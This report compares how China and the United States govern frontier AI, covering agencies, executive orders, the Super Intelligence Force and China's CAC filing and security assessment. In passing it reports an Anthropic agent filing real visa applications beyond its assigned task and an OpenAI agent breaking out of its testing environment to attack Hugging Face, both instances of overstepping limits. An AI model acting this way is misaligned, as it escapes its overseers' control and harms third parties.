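# How China and the United States Began to Govern the Safety and Security of Frontier AI

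## Terms, agencies and a timeline for both countries

China and the United States build most of the world's most capable AI systems. Since 2022 both governments have introduced rules, tests and agreements to keep those systems from causing serious harm, but as of December 2026 neither had a general AI law. China regulates mainly through administrative rules that each cover one kind of service, a method that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. Its legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. The US federal government relies mostly on executive orders, voluntary agreements, model testing and export controls, while states such as California have written their own statutes.

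### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. Because the category changes as models improve, any rule aimed at the frontier needs a test for which models it covers. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability as that test, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's main rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) instead apply to services offered to the Chinese public, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. They exclude research that the public cannot access.

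A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a user or withdraw the model.

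An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an agent that Anthropic, an American developer, had set to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

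Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The visa applications fall short of that. The model did something nobody had asked for, but nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that Anthropic could not stop it. An OpenAI agent came closer in the summer of 2026, when it broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* recounts.

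Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and an executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted it. The usage has spread to VOA, the government's broadcaster, whose *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains "SI" as what people commonly call AI. A federal document about "SI companies" is therefore about today's AI companies.

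### Anquan: safety and security in one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attack). In official Chinese use, it also covers protection against threats to the state. A translator has to pick one English word, and that choice affects how readers understand the text.

Chinese rules require certain online services to undergo an *anquan pinggu* (安全评估) before launch. The term is usually translated as "security assessment", though "safety assessment" would be just as faithful. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require the assessment for services with, in Legal 500's translation, "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the power to sway or organize large numbers of people. Neither English term fully conveys this, because an American engineer would take the first to mean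 a check for software that hackers could break into and the second to mean a test for dangerous malfunctions.

The same word is translated as "safety" in the English title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main technical document on AI risk. A reader who knows only the English would think the assessment and the framework address different concerns. It is wiser to read either English word in a translated Chinese document as covering both meanings unless the text narrows it.

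### Who can do what in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online and public-facing AI services, and the most important agency for a company about to launch one. It wrote most of the AI-specific rules and runs the filing system (*beian*, 备案), a registration that covered services must complete and that is, in practice, a condition of public launch. A security assessment, consisting of tests and paperwork, supports the filing. According to Legal 500, the CAC began a nationwide campaign in April 2026 against unlawful AI applications, including services that had skipped their filing, and a public complaints platform followed in June. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society points out that his dual role ties AI regulation directly to the control of information.

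TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC guidance. The committee cannot fine a company or block a launch, but its documents matter because regulators with those powers read them.

The other bodies each hold a piece:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and takes part in writing standards. It jointly issued the ethics-review rules of March 2026, which can send high-risk projects to outside experts.
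- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body, steers investment in data centers and computing. Asia Society sees it gaining leverage over cases in which technology, capital and national security meet.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research and sets innovation policy.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) holds the export controls, though the NDRC and other higher-ranking bodies can step into sensitive cases.
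- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, pursues AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime and supervises the security of company networks.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles intelligence and threats to the state.

Foreign visitors looking for a Chinese AI safety institute usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025. It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The association does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

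### Who can do what in the United States

The White House can move fastest, because a president can sign an executive order in a day. But an executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only if a statute authorizes it. The June 2026 order, for example, encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release, but developers may decline.

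The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Asia Society considers CAISI the government's largest pool of expertise in this kind of testing. CAISI can make recommendations but has no regulatory power to hold back a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

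The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has fewer model testers but far more legal power. It decides which chips and technologies may leave the country or reach foreign nationals. Asia Society reports that Commerce used export-control regulations in 2026 to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act against an AI company that misleads the public about its product. Only Congress can write federal statutes and fund agencies, and it has passed no statute specifically governing frontier AI. That leaves room for states to make their own rules. California requires developers to report serious incidents, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet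 the reporting threshold.

Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people with the skill to evaluate a frontier model are not the people with the power to act on the findings. That seems right, but the gap differs between the two countries. China already requires services to go through the CAC's filing system before they reach the public, but it lacks a strong evaluator of frontier risks within that system. The United States has built much of the capacity to evaluate models but has no general approval requirement before release. Adding a frontier test to China's existing process is mostly a technical job, while creating an approval process in the United States would require a political decision that Washington has so far avoided.

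### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary task force of senior officials to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names the other three leaders as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and religious organizations, among others.

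The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They also set up three committees, with Michael in charge of incident reporting, Kupor of critical infrastructure, and Ferguson of law enforcement (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

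The task force has used firmer language than its powers support. A few days before that meeting, after the visa applications came to light, it said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Yet *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter asks the group to examine whether the law should require companies to report breaches, which means the government has not yet created that duty. Clayton says that enforcement would run through the FTC or the Justice Department.

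What has it done since? On 12 November it discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, and Michael described progress on national standards for incident reports. On 3 December it met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge of September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that came out of the meeting:

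- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls on its models.
- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates are the most concrete thing the task force has produced. Outsiders can check whether they are met, though the White House statement, as CNA reports it, sets no penalty for missing one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected in October that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authorization from Congress, and nothing in the following two months addressed her objection.

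The Justice Department announced a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force coordinates the department's investigations and lawsuits involving AI and serves as its contact with Clayton's group. It can use the department's existing power to prosecute, which Clayton's group lacks.

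### Four levels of legal force

Official documents on AI in both countries range from law to promise, and their titles are a poor guide to which is which.

| Level | Effect on a company | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature makes it, and all lower rules must fit it | Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | California's SB 53, a state law of 2025 |
| Binding regulation | An agency makes it and can punish violations | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Export Administration Regulations |
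| Recommended standard | No penalty of its own, but a regulator may use it as a yardstick | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Incident practices from NIST and two security agencies (October 2026), the nearest equivalent |
| Voluntary pledge | Signatories keep it if they choose | AI Safety Commitments of Chinese developers (December 2024) | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) |

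A lower-ranking rule can affect companies more than a higher-ranking law. China's amended Cybersecurity Law addresses AI in its new Article 20, which requires the state to support innovation and strengthen supervision but gives companies no detailed duties. The 2023 measures on generative AI rank lower, but they change what a company does before launch.

Chinese standards marked GB, such as the one on labeling AI-generated content, are mandatory and so belong with binding regulation. Standards marked GB/T (T for *tuijian*, "recommended") are formally voluntary, but Legal 500 says regulators widely refer to them when judging whether a company has complied with the law, so ignoring one is risky. The American incident practices, which NIST issued with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, are not backed by a licensing authority that could use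 them this way. TC260's framework is guidance that later rules and standards draw on, and it ranks below even a GB/T standard.

Trump has called the White House Accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and legally it is. It could still have some indirect force, because the FTC might pursue a company for deception if it falsely claimed in public to have met the accord's terms.

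### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Country | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | China | Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| October 2022 | United States | Commerce restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| January 2023 | China | Rules on deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) take effect |
| August 2023 | China | Interim Measures for generative AI services take effect |
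| October 2023 | United States | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety and security |
| September 2024 | China | TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| January 2025 | United States | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| September 2025 | China | Rules on labeling AI-generated content take effect |
| September 2025 | China | TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework |
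| September 2025 | United States | California enacts SB 53 |
| October 2025 | China | The legislature adds an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law |
| March 2026 | China | Rules on ethics review of AI take effect |
| June 2026 | United States | President Trump signs an order on voluntary, classified testing of frontier models |
| July 2026 | China | Rules on humanlike AI companions take effect |
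| September 2026 | United States | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| October 2026 | United States | The Super Intelligence Force adopts its charter |
| December 2026 | United States | The task force and the Accord's signatories set dates for internal controls |

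## What each government says it wants to prevent

Both governments say they want to stop criminals and hostile states from using AI as a weapon. Chinese leaders also warn about losing control of the technology and about threats to political stability. The Trump administration has concentrated on cyberattacks, and it treats heavy regulation as a danger because the United States could lose its lead. These statements do not prove what either government will do, but officials in both systems work from them, and a harm that no leader mentions is unlikely to receive funding or a deadline.

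### Chinese statements since 2023

In October 2023 China's foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles on developing and governing AI. The ministry encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks and supported talks at the United Nations on a new international institution, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the paper, is an American nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI.

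China then made a domestic commitment in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior Communist Party officials that sets the country's economic and social course. The plenum's decision called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", as quoted in a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Some observers took this to mean that the government would build up its own work on frontier safety, but for months afterwards there was no clear sign of a government-linked safety institute.

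On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping devoted a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to AI, the first on the subject since 2018. The account by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has six paragraphs on his speech. Most of them are about how China can "win superiority" through its own chips and software, wider use of AI in industry, and better training. Xi turned to risk in the fifth, where he spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted AI to be controllable. That word can be misread, because elsewhere in the speech he used "autonomously controllable" for hardware and software that do not depend on foreign suppliers.

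In 2026 China's leaders began to speak more openly about loss of control. AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June that the risk of "losing control of technology" was increasingly prominent. On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there, as *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reported. Xi said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) that AI must stay "always under human control" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He repeated his 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in nearly the same words, and fifteen months later still described those systems as something to put in place.

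In the same part of the speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but Fortune (2026) mentioned the remark in the context of American-led restrictions that have kept China from some of the world's most advanced technology.

Public accounts of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, present it as a plan for growth. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) lists AI among the scientific frontiers the plan prioritizes, and Xi introduced the plan in Shanghai as a source of opportunities for other countries. At a business summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he again presented AI as a field for cooperation and growth. His remarks, as reported in Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026), contain no warning about AI.

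Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a darker and more political list of dangers in a CAC magazine in September 2026. He called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks. He wrote that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumors at low cost, which threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also wrote that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather secrets, and that Chinese users leak data when they enter sensitive material into foreign AI products. His proposals include a platform to monitor risks, stronger security reviews, more research on chips, and specific laws on AI research, development and use. China Daily's account of his article, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), does not mention an AI system escaping human control.

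### American orders and plans since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered a wider range of harms than anything his successor has signed. It addressed models that could help amateurs make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies with models above these thresholds had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so the government would have learned about large models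 early, but the number is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended those testing and reporting duties, according to the law firm Linklaters. The same month he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. His AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. New Space Economy (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The plan recommended federal research on how to understand and control AI systems, but as one item among many. A December 2025 order addressed preemption, meaning that federal policy would override state AI laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM reads the June 2026 order as building on it.

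Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The opening section credits American success partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Most of the rest assigns federal agencies tasks, nearly all of them about cybersecurity.

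| Deadline in 2026 | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Secretary of War; Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to the cyber defense of military and national security systems |
| 2 July | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain such tools |
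| 2 July | Treasury, consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others | Form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
| 2 July | White House budget office | Check whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that detect flaws |
| 1 August | Federal personnel office | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| 1 August | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for access to models |
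| None | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary access lasts up to 30 days and comes before a developer releases such a model to other trusted partners. Under a closing clause, this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval. Because the threshold measures only hacking ability, it would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but had little skill at cyberattacks. Biden's threshold would have covered that model if its training had used enough computing power.

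Trump had planned to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. It describes the final order as scaled back, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical. The sources may differ only in the weight they give to one change, the length of the government's early access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives had argued that such a long review would slow their releases.

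Trump's "morally binding" White House Accord of September 2026 kept to the voluntary approach. Because he uses "super intelligence" for today's AI, federal officials now lack an obvious separate word for the hypothetical systems that worry many safety researchers most.

### Four dangers compared

On misuse, the two governments agree most about cyberattacks. Chen wrote that AI makes it faster and easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, so attackers need less skill and money. The American order starts from much the same premise, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an attack vector. This shared fear does not make the two countries partners, because Chen had foreign states in mind as attackers and the American order speaks of "adversaries".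 Neither government would readily show the other the flaws it has found in its own power grid, for example. Biological weapons, a central concern in 2023, appear neither in the June order nor in China Daily's account of Chen's article. They returned to the American agenda in October 2026, when the Super Intelligence Force asked for a study of biosecurity.

China's top leaders now talk about loss of control more plainly than the White House does. Biden's order included it, but the June 2026 order does not, and its section on crime is written for cases in which a person "utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That section is a poor fit for an agent that attacks a company without being told to, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face later that summer. The difference between the two governments may be narrowing, since VOA has reported an agreement between Trump and Xi on human control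 of military AI, and the task force's October request for studies included the control of models. Xi and Li have warned about loss of control, but only briefly, and the state security minister's list suggests that his ministry has other worries.

The two governments differ most clearly on political stability. Chen put it near the top of his list, and he treats political rumors as a security threat in the same sense as cyberattacks. Washington has moved in the opposite direction. In its 2025 Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. The administration does care about the politics of chatbots, and it issued an order on "unbiased" AI alongside the plan, but that order governs what federal agencies buy, while China's content rules apply to services for the whole public.

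The fourth danger is falling behind the other country. Xi told the Politburo to win superiority in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) promises that the United States will remain "the global leader". Each side also sees the other's defensive measures as part of the threat. Chen complained about countries that restrict technology in the name of national security, while the June order promises to protect American intellectual property from theft. The two governments have to pursue their shared interest in preventing accidents while competing with each other, and an American safety proposal that would slow Chinese developers will look to Beijing like another restriction.

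### Safety against development

The official English version of Xi's Shanghai speech makes it sound as if China now puts safety ahead of development. In it, Xi says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, he used a standard formula, *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), which gives development and *anquan* equal weight. The next lines of the speech fit the Chinese wording better, since Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

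The Carnegie Endowment history argues that the balance between development and security shifts with China's confidence. Leaders loosen control to promote growth when they feel technologically behind, and tighten it when they feel strong. In April 2023, months after ChatGPT's release had shocked Beijing, the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected publicly, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final measures in July were much softer. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled her analysis with a phrase common in Party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If a country's weakness is an *anquan* problem, then faster development can count as a safety measure, and the formula of equal weight no longer helps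 officials choose between development and security when the two conflict.

In DigiChina's forum *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, one specialist sees Beijing emphasizing the spread of AI through the economy over backing a few national champions in a race to human-level AI. That goal might make Chinese leaders less eager to advance frontier AI whatever the risks, but it also gives them good reason to want models in factories and hospitals quickly.

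The American ranking of priorities is clearer. Trump's orders put innovation first but also call for security, so that the "best and most secure technology" reaches users rapidly. The cut from 90 days to 30 reflects this ranking and closely resembles what happened in China in 2023. Each government drafted something stricter and retreated after hearing from its developers, though China still adopted binding rules and the American arrangement is voluntary.

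### The dispute over China's meaning

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment see a real change in how much Chinese discussion of *anquan* concerns catastrophe rather than the Party. Before late 2022, they argue, "AI safety" in China largely meant control over content. Senior academics with government connections then began to call for attention to catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. Around January 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments much like those that developers worldwide had made in Seoul the year before. CnAISDA was launched weeks later, and Xi's warning to the Politburo followed. The researchers conclude only that frontier safety "appears to be a rising concern".

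MIRI claims more boldly that China has consistently shown willingness to engage on global governance since at least 2017, and lists twelve entries in support. The list is weaker than it looks. Four of the entries concern academics, who do not set policy, and most of the officials were addressing foreigners at the United Nations, in Davos or in Shanghai. The quotation from Xi's 2026 speech stops just before his complaint about overstretching national security, so readers don't learn that he made the two points together. The list also omits the Politburo session, which is probably the best evidence because Xi was instructing the officials who run China there.

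Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, thinks Western readers have mistaken a shared vocabulary for a shared concern. He was responding to Carnegie's Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, among others, and to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville points to a Chinese standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. Its list of 31 main risks puts violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample test questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies he counts as signatories of the safety commitments had contributed to the standard, so he infers that they understood "safety"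 in much the same way in both documents.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

This is good evidence about what a company must do to launch a chatbot in China, but much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since a government can demand obedient chatbots and also fear an AI that escapes control. A model that avoids a question about Uyghurs might have strong safeguards against helping with a bioweapon, or none, and Colville's questions could not show which.

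Neither camp denies that *anquan* includes protecting the Party. Even the Carnegie Endowment history describes content control as the paramount priority of Chinese AI policy between 2020 and 2022. The camps disagree about whether Beijing would now also make sacrifices to reduce catastrophic risk. Xi's vocabulary cannot settle that, because in a single paragraph of the Shanghai speech he uses *anquan* for AI that people can control, for the line that regulators must hold, and for the national security of states.

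One of Colville's objections would still hold even if the Carnegie reading were right. Some Western safety researchers consider AI that helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, a filter that a Chinese regulator requires for the sake of *anquan* is part of that risk.

### Telling a signal from a priority

Leaders can issue a warning without giving anything up, so the useful evidence is decisions that require a government to give up something it wants and that censorship alone would not explain.

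China's generative AI rules exempt research, which makes sense if the government is worried about what citizens read. But a model that resists its developers or finds new ways to hack is dangerous even inside the laboratory. A binding Chinese rule on unreleased models would therefore be strong evidence that the government is worried about catastrophe, because such a rule would do little to help censorship.

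It would mean even more if regulators held back a model that passed every political test but failed one on weapons or control. An open-weight model would be the hardest to block, because Beijing would be giving up influence it plainly values. Xi encouraged open source in Shanghai, and NPR notes that China's open models appeal to users across the developing world, partly because of their price.

Chen's proposed monitoring platform may provide an earlier test of the two readings. Colville's gains support if the platform mostly tracks rumors and data leaks, while the Carnegie reading gains support if it collects reports of models that deceive their testers or resist shutdown.

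The US government does not do well on the same test. Its officials describe frontier AI as a security problem, but they let developers decide whether to give the government early access to their models. In 2026 the Commerce Department did use binding power over a model, to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. This record suggests that the government prioritizes controlling who abroad can use American AI, while testing before release remains voluntary. A stronger test would be how it responded if a developer refused the 30-day review for a model that the NSA had designated as covered, and then released it anyway.

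## China's filing and security assessment before a public launch

A chatbot must go through the CAC's filing and security assessment before it opens to the Chinese public, while the United States has no general federal filing for AI models. Chinese regulators built the procedure for recommendation feeds, before the chatbots it now covers existed, and then extended it twice. That history explains much of what they test for.

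### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The CAC opened its online filing system on 1 March 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect the same day. Regulators worried that feeds could steer opinion and behavior without anyone outside the company knowing how, so they required filings from services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". These criteria still determine who must file. Months before ChatGPT came out, the rules' definition of a recommendation algorithm included "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms, as translated in Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

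Rules on deep synthesis followed in January 2023. Their main target was deepfakes, but the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also list "question-and-answer dialogues" among the technologies covered. The rules extended filing to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. They also required app stores to check whether a service had completed its assessment and filing, and to keep it off the market if it had broken the rules. According to the state newspaper Global Times, the CAC was still telling companies in June 2023 to file as soon as possible if they had not done so.

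The CAC and six other regulators then issued the final text of the interim measures on generative AI on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires generative services with public opinion properties to use the 2022 filing system, rather than a new procedure, and to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions".

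TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known as TC260-003, gave companies the first detailed account of that assessment on 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, said it set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, succeeded TC260-003 on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the new standard. Other rules, such as those on labeling AI-generated content and on humanlike companions, add duties for particular uses.

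### One chatbot, step by step

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a text chatbot and wants to open it to everyone in mainland China. It must first decide whether the chatbot has public opinion properties or could mobilize people. None of the three regulations defines these criteria. A general chatbot that discusses the news with millions of users would clearly qualify, but a public tool that only sharpens old photographs might not. In that case, the tool's provider would still have to follow the interim measures but would not have to file under Article 17.

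The chatbot needs a filing, so the company carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside body to do it. Under TC260-003, the report marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and gives supporting evidence. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety work and the manager responsible for legality all sign, though the legal representative may sign in two capacities. If the chatbot fails a requirement, the company can show that a different measure achieves the same effect or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. The overall conclusion then becomes "partially met", and TC260-003 does not specify whether that is enough for a launch.

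The company then submits its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of the algorithm and the information it intends to publish. TC260-003 required any chatbot built on another company's model to use a model with its own filing. This would have ruled out an American model that its developer had never filed in China. The 2025 standard does not repeat this requirement, though the interim measures still require companies to use foundation models from "lawful sources".

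The CAC's national or provincial office receives the file. Under the 2022 rules, it must grant the filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete. Formally, this is a registration, and officials do not need to find that the chatbot is safe. But the rules also let the CAC and other agencies conduct their own security assessment of an algorithm and set a deadline for fixing problems, so officials can still act if they object to something in the file.

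The 2022 rules require a company to file within ten working days of providing the service, which would let it launch first. But Legal 500 describes the filing and any required assessment as steps to complete before launch. The duty on app stores may help explain how registration became a requirement for launching, since a mobile chatbot is hard to launch if no store will carry it.

Once the filing goes through, the company gets a number, which it must display in its app with a link to the published information. It has ten working days to report any change in what it filed. If the company finds illegal output, it must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to regulators. Regulators can also inspect the service and ask where the training data came from. The 2025 standard calls for another assessment after an important model update, and the company again organizes it. A developer that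 replaces its model every few months will therefore do much of the later checking itself.

### The tests in numbers

Both standards begin with the training data. The company samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before and after collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" (a separate category for undesirable content). It then samples the training data as a whole.

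The company writes the questions used to test its model's answers. The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of 14 other risks. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer.

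That last set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoids every political question will fail. The developer has to train it to give acceptable answers.

Suppose the Hangzhou company trained its chatbot on 50 million documents and got the following results. The thresholds come from the 2025 standard, but the results are invented.

| Check | Minimum sample | Passing result | The Hangzhou chatbot |
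|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of listed risks | 3,872 of 4,000 (96.8%): pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of listed risks | 4,925,000 of 5,000,000 (98.5%): pass |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks | 931 of 1,000 (93.1%): pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 281 of 300 (93.7%): fail |
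| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 9 of 300 (3%): pass |

The chatbot falls four short of the 285 refusals it needs, so the company trains it to be more cautious and tests it again. Now it refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions (97 percent), but it also refuses 18 of the 300 legitimate ones (6 percent), three more than the limit. After a third round of training, the figures are 286 and 14, and it passes both tests. Making a chatbot more cautious can cause it to fail the test on legitimate questions, which is sensible because a chatbot that refused every question would otherwise pass.

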